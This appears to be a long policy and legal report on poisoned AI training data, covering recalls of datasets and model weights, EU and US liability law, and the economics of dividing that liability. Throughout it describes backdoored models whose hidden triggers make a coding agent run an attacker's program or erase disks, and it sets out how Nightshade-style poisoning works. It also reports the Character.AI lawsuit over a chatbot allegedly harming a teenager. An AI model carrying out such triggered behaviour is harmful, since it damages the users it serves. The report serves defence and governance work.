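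Unlearning can occasionally work better than retraining when some of the poisoned data have not been identified. Goel and colleagues found that one method, which weakens the weights most important to the known bad examples, removed a simple backdoor from an image model when they had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) reports that Potion did worse as the share of poisoned data grew in tests on a standard image dataset. When 2% of the training data were poisoned, Potion nearly eliminated a backdoor with little loss of accuracy. At 10%, it removed the backdoor but cut accuracy from 95.6% to 18.2%, and at 20% it ruined the model and left the backdoor working most of the time.

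Finding and removing every abuse image in a dataset would not be enough to prevent models trained on it from generating new ones. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) notes that image models combine what they have learned, so a model trained on lawful pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to produce abuse images without having seen any. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. A recall notice for such a dataset should explain this, because developers might otherwise believe that removing the listed files solves the problem.

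### Why nobody can call back released weights

All four remedies depend on the developer controlling the model people use. The developer has that control when the model runs on its own computers, where one change protects every customer. But published weights are ordinary files that anyone can download and run offline for years, and the files do not send the developer any record of who has them. Asking hosts to remove the model stops only new downloads from those hosts.

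Hashes are less useful for tracing weights than for tracing data. Later developers train the model further, merge it with others or compress it to run on a laptop, which changes the file's hash but may keep the backdoor. A host can still find many of these versions if their publishers named the original model, but not all publishers do. A contaminated model that a recall misses remains as dangerous as on the day of its release unless users replace it with something better, because models, unlike food, don't spoil.

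A recall can therefore realistically aim to reach the holders who want to know about the fault. A developer can publish a repaired version, a test that detects the fault and, where this wouldn't help attackers, a small patch for models derived from the original. Businesses whose services use the weights can act on this notice, and a law can require them to, but it will have little effect on a person who wants the harmful behaviour.

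### Legal powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives authorities several recall powers, although these were not designed specifically for contaminated data. Its definition of a recall includes disabling a system as well as having it returned, which suits software.

Article 20 resembles the food rule. A provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. This duty, like the others for high-risk systems, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

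Article 79, which has applied since August 2026, lets national market surveillance authorities evaluate an AI system that they have reason to think presents a risk. If they find that it breaches the Act, they can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, and can impose the measure themselves if the operator fails to act. Until the duties for high-risk systems begin, however, authorities will find fewer breaches to base an order on. Fifteen working days is also a long time to leave a coding agent in use if it runs an attacker's program when triggered.

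The European Commission oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. Under the Commission's text of *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can discuss the problem with the provider first. Although the text says "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes recall as the most extreme measure, for use when the AI Office has found non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. A backdoor in a modest model might not meet either condition if the provider's documentation is in order.

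None of these articles covers datasets. If a curator refused to withdraw a poisoned dataset, officials could use the AI Act against the models trained on it but not against the dataset itself. Data protection law can require deletion, as LAION was told in Hamburg, but only of personal data.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had to delete face-recognition models it built with its users' photographs. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the pictures from its face-recognition system and any models built on them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

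All three cases were settlements with companies that had misused personal data. To order the deletion of a poisoned model, the FTC would probably have to argue that selling it was unfair or deceptive. That would be easiest if the developer had advertised the model as safe or kept selling it after learning of the fault. A deletion order also binds only the company, not other people who have downloaded the model's weights. The orders still set a useful precedent that faults in training data can extend to the model, which may have to be deleted along with the data.

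### A draft recall procedure

The following procedure takes its severity classes from American food law and its automatic duty to act from European law. The time limits are proposals and run from when a party confirms the fault or receives notice of it.

| Class | Examples | Stop supplying | Notify the authority, hosts and known recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: serious harm is reasonably likely, or possession is illegal | A coding agent runs an attacker's program; links to abuse images | At once, within 24 hours at most | Within 24 hours |
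| II: harm is limited or reversible | A trigger makes a chatbot produce gibberish | Within 3 working days | Within 3 working days |
| III: harm is unlikely | Mislabelled or out-of-date material in a low-risk dataset | With the next version | Within 30 days |

The curator or vendor declares the recall of a dataset, and the developer declares the recall of a model. Each must act on what it knows without waiting for a request. The authority declares the recall if the responsible party is unknown, refuses, or is a volunteer who can't manage it. To avoid the FDA's delays, the party declaring the recall chooses a provisional class and starts immediately, and the authority has two working days to change the class. The law should state that "reasonable probability" does not mean certainty, so that officials don't wait for conclusive proof.

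An outsider who finds the fault tells the curator or developer and the authority at the same time. For Class I, the public notice follows within 24 hours, so neither the finder nor the curator can keep the fault secret. The notice may leave out the exact trigger or the illegal links.

In a food recall, each firm notifies the next. If dataset recalls worked the same way and each step took a day, a notice passing from one curator to another, then to a developer, a later developer and a business customer would reach the customer four days after the first curator confirmed the fault. A public register of recalled lot codes and hashes would let everyone check on the first day, and software could check it automatically before each download or training run. Direct notices are still necessary for recipients who don't check the register. Hosts must block the listed files within 24 hours of a Class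 I notice, search for derived datasets and models that name the recalled dataset, and leave the notice at the old address.

Every developer that used the lot must report within three working days which of its models are affected. In a Class I recall, it must in the meantime filter, roll back or switch off any affected model that it runs itself. It may rely on a filter for at most 90 days, unless the authority extends the period because retraining is under way.

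A dataset recall can close when hosts have blocked the files and every known business recipient has confirmed deleting or isolating its copy. The authority then checks these confirmations itself. In a Class I recall it checks all of them, because some shops kept selling ByHeart formula after receiving recall notices. An investigator keeps one sealed copy of the dataset, but only the hashes of any material that is illegal to keep.

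If the developer runs the model itself, the authority can close the recall once an outside tester can no longer produce the fault, even with variants of the trigger and after further training. For published weights, the authority should record the recall as "contained" once the main hosts have removed the model and a repaired version is available. The register entry then stays open indefinitely, because copies of the old weights will still be in use.

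## What current law makes curators, hosts and developers answer for

A recall removes a contaminated product from use but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed. No court has yet ruled on who must pay for harm from poisoned training data. A victim would have to rely on laws about defective products, negligence, publishing and computer crime, most of which predate language models.

Suppose an attacker plants poisoned documents on the web. A curator collects them into a dataset, a host distributes it, and a developer trains a coding agent on it. A freelance photographer runs the agent on her laptop, where it encounters the trigger and erases the disk. Under strict liability, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her loss, while a negligence claim also requires her to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care.

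### Developers in the EU

In Europe, a victim's best claim will usually be against the developer, under the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. The developer counts as the manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

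Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products first supplied in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The original text left out products supplied on 9 December itself, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this. Models released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the change comes from an update or the system's own continued learning. An older model could therefore come under the new rules if an update makes it more dangerous and gives it a purpose that its developer did not foresee in the first risk assessment.

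Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. The photographer could claim the cost of recovering her family pictures, unless she had a free backup, but not her clients' pictures. A company whose servers the same agent erased would need to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. This is a large gap, because businesses are the most likely victims of a poisoned coding agent. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination, although other laws may cover them.

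### Defects, components and control

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable uses and users, whether it can learn after release, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. It may also consider a recall, but a recall doesn't by itself create a presumption that the product was defective. An agent that erases a disk when it reads a certain phrase would almost certainly be defective. A warning in the terms of use would not change that, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

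A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Legislators probably had pacemakers and similar devices in mind, but the rule also fits AI models, because every copy of a model's weights is identical. If one user proves that a version contains a backdoor, later claimants should find it much easier to prove a defect.

The manufacturer is also liable for defective components within its control. A component is any item, tangible or intangible, that someone integrates into the product or connects to it. It is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates or supplies it, or authorises someone else to do so or consents to their doing so. A developer that trains on a vendor's data can't avoid liability for the resulting model by blaming the vendor.

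Control also affects how long the developer stays responsible. A manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control of its software after the sale. If a poisoned update contaminates a clean model a year after release, the developer is liable for that defect. The developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the model needs to stay safe, unless supplying or installing it is beyond the developer's control, for example because the owner ignored the update.

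### Getting evidence from the developer

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The photographer can't inspect the developer's training data, so Article 9 lets her ask the court to order disclosure once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The developer must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. It can also require the developer to compile scattered evidence into a form she can understand.

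Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove. The developer can rebut each presumption.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The developer withholds its tests for backdoors |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The agent doesn't keep a log that the law requires |
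| The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use | A defect | The agent erases a disk while renaming files |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage | A known trigger makes the agent erase disks, and a disk is empty |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Experts can't explain why the agent acted as it did |

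The last presumption suits AI particularly well. The directive's recitals, or introductory notes, cite machine learning as a reason why proof may be too difficult. They add that a claimant need not explain the system's characteristics or how these make the causal link harder to prove. A victim can therefore win against a developer without tracing the fault to a dataset.

Provenance records still matter, but the disclosure rule may not give claimants access to them, for two reasons. The developer has to disclose only the evidence it has, so if it never recorded where its data came from, it has nothing to withhold and the first presumption doesn't apply. Missing records would lead to a presumption only if keeping them were a mandatory safety requirement. The rule also applies only to the parties in the case, so unless the claimant sues the curator too, access to the curator's records depends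 on national procedure.

Suing the curator would be much harder. The presumptions help link a defective product to the victim's loss, but none expressly links a contaminated dataset to the defect in the model. To prove that link, the claimant would still need much of the traceback evidence described earlier, including retraining tests if possible.

### The developer's defences

Under Article 11, the defendant has to prove any defence it relies on.

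| Defence | How it might apply to contaminated data |
|---|---|
| The defendant never supplied the product commercially | May protect an unpaid researcher whose experimental model somebody else released |
| The defect probably arose after the product's release | Fails if the cause was software or an update within the developer's control |
| The defect resulted from complying with the law | Would apply only if a law had required the developer to use the faulty data |
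| Scientific knowledge at the time could not reveal the defect | Possible for a well-hidden backdoor |
| The product's design, or its maker's instructions, caused the defect | Could protect an annotation company that followed the developer's faulty instructions |
| The defect lies in a part that a later modifier did not affect | Could protect a firm that fine-tuned a model with an inherited backdoor |

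The defence based on scientific knowledge will probably be the most disputed. The court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't plead ignorance of published work on poisoning. But the developer could argue that no test available at the time would have revealed a backdoor with a secret trigger. The claimant might reply that a simple hash check would have exposed the altered files before training. The court would then have to decide, without guidance from the directive, whether finding bad data amounts to discovering a defect in the model.

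The fine-tuning defence raises a similar difficulty. A workshop that repaints a car can show that it never touched the brakes, but a firm that fine-tunes a model may slightly change every weight. The firm would have to argue that a "part" of a model means a behaviour, not a set of weights. It could support this argument by showing that the trigger already worked in the model it downloaded.

Under Article 13, the developer remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The directive gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. The court can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for instance by neglecting to install a security update. The developer can't exclude or cap its liability to the victim by contract.

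When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays may then seek a contribution from the others under national law. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from that company.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the party responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release. This limit extends to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but not if only the defect is slow to appear. If an attacker first uses a trigger in the eleventh year, the victim may have no claim, unless a substantial modification has restarted the ten-year period.

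### Uneven national law

EU directives take effect mainly through national laws, and some countries will miss the deadline of 9 December 2026. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, as finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

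A victim generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. If a country is late putting the directive into national law, the victim has to rely on weaker alternatives to a claim under the new rules. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ after the deadline. Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or weaker, but they have some choice over the defence based on scientific knowledge. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. The victim of a backdoor that nobody could have discovered might therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose an easier test for the presumption based on difficulty of proof, which may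 conflict with the directive.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help victims with fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, a business that suffers losses from a poisoned agent depends on its contract and on the fault-based liability laws of the 27 member states.

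### Developers in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and many courts have not decided whether an AI system is a product. A victim can also sue for negligence. Because poisoning is foreseeable, the dispute would mainly be about what a careful developer should have done to prevent or limit it. The attacker's crime does not necessarily excuse the developer, because courts often hold a defendant liable for failing to guard against a foreseeable crime. Contract law usually governs purely financial losses, and software contracts often limit what the customer can recover.

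The most informative case so far concerns a chatbot rather than poisoned data. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed (*Order*, 2025). At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

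Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. On negligence, she found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

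This distinction between a product's functions and its ideas could lead courts to treat cases of contaminated data differently. An agent that erases a disk has malfunctioned much as a faulty machine does. If poisoning instead makes a chatbot recommend a dangerous diet, the developer could argue that the harm came from an idea. The victim would reply that the defect was the hidden trigger, not the advice. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the Florida ruling as part of a wider trend towards judging software by its functions and design. Law professor Eric Goldman is more critical, writing in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the tragic facts and the new technology had flummoxed the judge.

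Garcia's claim against Google is the closest precedent for suing a supplier further up the chain. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It may also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration caused the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model, contributed technology, and supplied computing services that the app could not have existed without. Judge Conway allowed the claim to proceed, but wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's denial that it created, designed or managed any part of the app.

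In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, but didn't disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied a component, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

A data vendor that produces examples to a developer's specifications and helps fit them into training would have a role similar to the one Garcia alleged Google had. A curator whose dataset anyone can download could cite the judge's remark about public technology, but the comparison is imperfect because the remark concerned the use of similar technology, while the curator's actual files go into the training run.

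Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or supplying an unreasonably dangerous system. A business that deploys another company's system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the system. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

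### Is a dataset a product? Mushrooms and flight charts

A curator's liability for a contaminated dataset depends partly on whether the law treats data like a book or like a tool. American courts have decided cases about both.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book, because strict liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. It also rejected the negligence claim, holding that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

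Jeppesen, which publishes navigation charts for pilots, fared much worse before the same court in *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), a case about a crash near Las Vegas. The figures on Jeppesen's chart were correct, but its two drawings of the landing approach appeared to share a scale when they did not. The court upheld the finding that the chart was a defective product.

*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is closer to a curator's position, because the fault came from somebody else's data. A cargo plane crashed into a mountain in Alaska, killing its crew of six. The government had designed the landing procedure, and Jeppesen turned it into a chart. The company argued that it had reproduced the government's information accurately, but the Ninth Circuit upheld its liability because the chart was Jeppesen's own product. The company had also been able to detect errors and ask the government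 to correct them.

In *Winter*, the same court later distinguished the charts as highly technical tools. It compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about using one. It added that software might be a product if it failed to do what its designers intended.

A dataset has features of both a chart and a book. It resembles a chart because a training program processes the files mechanically, without judging their accuracy as a reader could. This argument is strongest for narrow, technical collections, such as labelled scans for a cancer detector. A web crawl contains novels, news and political argument, and making its curator strictly liable for every page would raise the concern about free expression that decided *Winter*. Courts might reasonably treat the two kinds of dataset differently.

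Even if a dataset is a product, strict liability normally applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise commercially distribute such products, so it would cover a company that sells medical images but not a volunteer. A curator might also be liable for what it promises. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California court let a woman sue a magazine publisher for negligent misrepresentation after she slipped in shoes that carried its seal of approval. By analogy, a curator that advertises a dataset as "screened for poisoning" takes a greater legal risk than one that makes no promises.

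### Datasets under the EU directive

The EU's highest court took a similar view of published advice in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this approach in its recitals, which exclude information, including the content of digital files such as e-books, from the definition of a product. A file that controls a machine, such as a design for a 3D printer, does count as a product.

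The definition of a component is wider and includes any intangible item or raw material integrated into a product. The recitals give a feed of traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a related service that can count as a component. They also refer to cases where a component "itself is a product", which suggests that some components are not. A dataset might therefore be a component of a model even if it is not itself a product.

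The opposing argument is that training does not integrate a dataset into a model, because it uses the files to adjust the weights without including them in the model. A court could compare the dataset to a mould, which shapes a product without becoming part of it. If judges accept this, victims would have no claim against data vendors under the directive, though they could still sue under national negligence law. Either way, the developer would remain liable for the defective model and could pursue the vendor under their contract. A legislator could settle the matter by adding training data to the definition of a component.

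A claimant would still have to show that the dataset itself was defective. That might be difficult for a general web crawl, because developers know that such crawls contain errors and malicious pages. It would be easier for a set of sample conversations that a vendor sold as ready for training.

### Volunteers and free releases

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for its defects. The exemption mentions only software, and a dataset of articles or photographs is not software in the ordinary sense.

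Volunteer curators should not be liable under the directive, which covers only products supplied commercially. According to its recitals, open-source volunteers are not liable because they have not placed a product or component on the market. The same reasoning protects someone who gives away a dataset as a hobby. A short amendment mentioning datasets would still be useful, since few volunteers can afford to test this argument in court.

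Supplying data can be a commercial activity even if the data is free. The directive covers goods that businesses supply free of charge, for example in a sponsorship campaign. A cloud company that publishes a free dataset to attract customers would probably be acting commercially. So would a curator that provides software in return for personal data, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A non-profit body normally falls outside the rules unless it runs a business from the same dataset.

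The directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Many "open" models are released as weights without the training data or code, and some licences restrict commercial use, so a court could decide that such a model isn't open-source software. Even if it is, a company that publishes the weights to promote its paid services may be acting commercially.

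### Hosts and the duty to name a supplier

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American hosts strong protection by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A host sued for distributing a poisoned dataset that a user uploaded can argue that the claim treats it as the publisher. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service kept this immunity even after it had received notice of harmful posts. Under that reasoning, an American host that ignores a warning about a poisoned file may still not be liable to people harmed by the file.

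The immunity does not cover federal crimes, such as knowingly distributing child abuse images, or content that the host creates itself. It may not cover harmful features of the service either. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which followed a fatal car crash, the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed because the claim concerned the app's design and not anyone's post. A host might face a similar claim if its own conversion program corrupted a dataset. It could also be liable for falsely stating that it had scanned the files and found them safe.

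Section 230 might also protect curators. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that the editor of an email newsletter could keep his immunity after selecting and lightly editing someone else's message, if he reasonably believed the sender meant it for publication. A curator who collects public web pages does something similar. But no court has decided whether Section 230 protects a curator from a claim that the dataset was a defective component.

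Claimants might instead accuse a host of assisting the attacker. In the Character.AI case, the judge noted that this requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. She contrasted Google's tailored services with Twitter's general ones. The US Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for providing terrorists with the same services it provided to everyone else. A dataset host that offers every user the same storage is much closer to Twitter than to Google.

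European hosts have a narrower exemption under the Digital Services Act. A host is not liable for what its users store as long as it doesn't know about illegal activity or content and, for damages claims, doesn't know of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. The law does not require it to monitor everything. A host can lose the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it.

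This rule is easy to apply to abuse images, but poisoned text may look innocent. A few pages of odd prose are not illegal just because a model could learn a trigger from them. The attack they are part of may be illegal, however, so a well-documented report should usually be enough to require action, though a bare message that a file is "poisoned" might not be.

The Product Liability Directive adds a rule for distributors. Suppose the photographer bought the agent from an online reseller and can't identify any manufacturer, importer or other responsible company in the EU. She can ask the reseller to name one, or to name its own supplier. If the reseller does neither within a month, it becomes liable for the defective product. Like the older rules on food records, this one requires each business to know only its immediate supplier. If three distributors in turn each take the full month to name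 their supplier, the photographer will wait three months.

An online marketplace that connects buyers with sellers has this duty only if it leads consumers to believe that it, or a trader it controls, is supplying the product. A cloud company that sells access to another firm's model under its own brand could count as the manufacturer. A host of free datasets is probably outside the rule, since it doesn't sell them to consumers and a dataset may not be a product. The rule may therefore help a victim find the developer, but it won't identify who supplied the training data.

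### The poisoner, and artists who alter their own work

Someone who deliberately plants harmful data has the weakest defence. A victim could sue for intentional harm, and the developer could sue for the cost of repairing or retraining the model. An annotator who sabotages a dataset also breaks a contract. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance sued a former intern for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million, alleging that he had sabotaged its model training. The case concerned code tampering rather than poisoned data, but it shows that a developer can bring such a claim when it knows who was responsible.

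Poisoning may also be a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly transmitting information or code and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program, and victims can sue if their losses reach $5,000. The Act would plainly cover breaking into a host and replacing its files. If the attacker only publishes a page that a developer's crawler later copies, the defence will argue that the developer fetched the data itself. European law prohibits intentionally interfering with computer data "without right", which leaves room for a similar argument. No court has decided this question for training data.

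The attacker will often be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The EU directive therefore keeps the developer fully liable to the victim. The developer then bears the cost of finding the attacker and recovering the money.

Some people alter data openly, for reasons that many sympathise with. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, makes changes to an artist's pictures that viewers hardly notice. A model trained on enough of these pictures might draw a cat when asked for a dog. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could disrupt a widely used image generator's output for a particular prompt. The researchers want to make it more expensive for developers to train on art without permission.

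An artist who uses Nightshade has a much better defence than someone who hijacks a lapsed domain. She alters only her own work on her own page, and she doesn't break into anything. If the developer had no right to copy the pictures, a judge may have little sympathy for its retraining costs. The developer would argue that she intended to damage its model and that copyright law already gives her a remedy. Its case would be stronger if it had a licence, or if she had uploaded the altered pictures to a dataset and described them as ordinary training images.

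A model that draws the wrong animal injures nobody, but someone who alters medical images to punish developers could foresee that a patient might suffer. The patient might then have a negligence claim against that person, even if the developer had copied the images unlawfully. The law has long limited how far people may go to protect their property. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser injured by a spring-loaded shotgun in an empty farmhouse.

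## Choosing a rule for dividing the liability

Under current law, a victim's best claim is usually against the developer, and few rules settle how much the developer can recover from the vendor or curator whose data caused the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no jurisdiction has yet divided this liability deliberately. It draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accidents, under which the loss should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any party that faces no liability will tend to spend too little on prevention. A legislator must also consider whether victims will be paid and whether firms will gain or lose by keeping records, because a rule that prevents faults well can still do badly on either point, and the reverse is also true.

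### What lawsuits have done for food

American companies that make unsafe food are strictly liable for the illness it causes. In *Accountability Doesn't Change*, an Institute of Food Technologists interview, the lawyer Bill Marler explains that a lettuce processor or a restaurant grilling hamburgers counts as a manufacturer. Against a manufacturer, his clients have to prove only that the food was contaminated and made them ill. A shop that sells a sealed can of peas is usually liable only if it breached a duty, for instance by selling a dented can.

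Buzby and Frenzen (1999), economists at the US Department of Agriculture, estimated in *Food Safety and Product Liability* that fewer than one in 10,000 foodborne illnesses leads to a lawsuit. They examined 294 claims and found that firms paid compensation in 56% of them, with a median payment of $2,000 before legal fees.

Buzby and Frenzen's later article, *Juries Award Higher Amounts for Severe Foodborne Illnesses* (2004), covers 175 lawsuits that ended in court between 1988 and 1997. Claimants won 55 of them, or 31.4%, with a median award of $25,560. The average over all 175, counting losses as zero, was $41,888, but two awards accounted for 51% of the total awarded. A larger study, *Penalties for Foodborne Illness* (2015), reports similar results for 511 jury trials between 1979 and 2014. Claimants won 34.8% of them, and the median award was $32,264. They won less often against wealthy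 defendants but received more when they won.

In the USDA's sample, claimants who could name the germ won 42% of the time and received $82,333 on average, again counting losses as zero. Those who could not name one received $4,554 on average. Even under strict liability, the claimant has to connect the illness to the food. Victims of a poisoned model will face the same problem unless the law presumes the connection.

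Trials are a poor guide to claims as a whole. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, legal observers suspect that as many as 95% of claims end in confidential settlements, and the settled claims may be the strongest. Confidentiality also keeps other firms from learning much from a competitor's mistake. Large outbreaks are harder to hide. The restaurant chain behind a 1993 outbreak of E. coli lost an estimated $160 million in 18 months, then rebuilt its safety programme and changed how the fast-food industry handled meat. Lost business and bad publicity probably mattered more than damages. A backdoor that harms thousands of users in the same way could have a similar effect on developers, but a single unexplained failure probably would not.

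Researchers disagree about whether strict liability makes food safer. Bahalou Horeh, Elbakidze and Sant'Anna (2022), in *Foodborne illnesses and product liability in the U.S*, compared American states from 1998 to 2018. States that combined strict liability with punitive damages had about 62 more reported illnesses and three more reported outbreaks than they otherwise would have. But the researchers found no reliable link between the rule and deaths or hospital admissions, so it may have increased reporting rather than illness. An earlier study by Maria Loureiro, using data from 1990 to 2000, found that the same rule reduced reported illness.

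The newer result is fragile because the method compares each state with itself over time, and only eight jurisdictions changed their rule during the period. The effect was also not significant in an alternative statistical model. For training data, the most useful possibility is that liability leads people to report more faults, since a developer can't repair an unreported backdoor.

Some economists doubt that product liability is worth its cost. *Food-borne Illnesses and Liability in the U.S* (Bahalou Horeh, Elbakidze and Sant'Anna, 2021) summarises an argument by Polinsky and Shavell that the legal expenses exceed what victims receive, that firms already want to protect their sales, and that many victims have insurance. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association, replies in *Food Safety and the Civil Justice System* (2015) that the market can't punish unsafe firms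 when 81% of foodborne illnesses have no identified cause. That is a fair objection to relying on reputation, but victims can't sue an unidentified firm either, so both reputation and liability depend on tracing.

### How traceability moves the cost upstream

*Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) sets out the standard model of this connection. In its supply chain of farms, marketers and consumers, either a farm or a marketer can make the food unsafe. Better traceability raises the expected liability costs of both farms and marketers, which gives them a reason to supply safer food.

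A simplified version shows how. Suppose a farm's contaminated food causes harm D. Let t be the chance that the victim can identify the marketer, and s the chance that the marketer can then identify the farm and pass on the cost. If contamination occurs, the farm expects to pay tsD. Let p(x) be the probability of contamination when the farm spends x on prevention. The farm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)tsD

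The farm keeps spending until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected payments, which is where −p′(x)tsD = 1. The right amount for society is where −p′(x)D = 1, so the farm spends too little whenever ts is less than one. If t is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the farm treats $1,000 of harm as if it were $200. Raising s to 0.8 doubles that to $400. But if victims can never identify the marketer, t is zero and better records between marketers and farms have no effect on the farm's spending.

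For a poisoned model, t is the chance that a victim can hold the developer liable, and s is the chance that the developer can pass the cost to a supplier. The presumptions in the EU's Product Liability Directive should raise t, and provenance records should raise s. A law that raised only one would miss much of the possible benefit.

Pouliot and Sumner also found that food becomes less safe as the number of farms and marketers grows. Shared blame is one possible reason. If nobody can tell which of 100 suppliers caused a loss and they split the cost equally, a supplier that prevents $100 of harm saves itself only $1. This problem is extreme for web data, which has millions of authors.

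Several assumptions in this reasoning are doubtful for data. Pouliot and Sumner treat improvements in traceability as the result of outside forces, but data vendors decide what to record and may prefer to record little if the records could be used to sue them. The simplified version also assumes that every trace is correct and that every supplier can pay. Starbird, Amanor-Boadu and Roberts allow for imperfect tracing in *Traceability, Moral Hazard, and Food Safety*. In their model, producers gain from carelessness unless tracing reaches a minimum level of accuracy.

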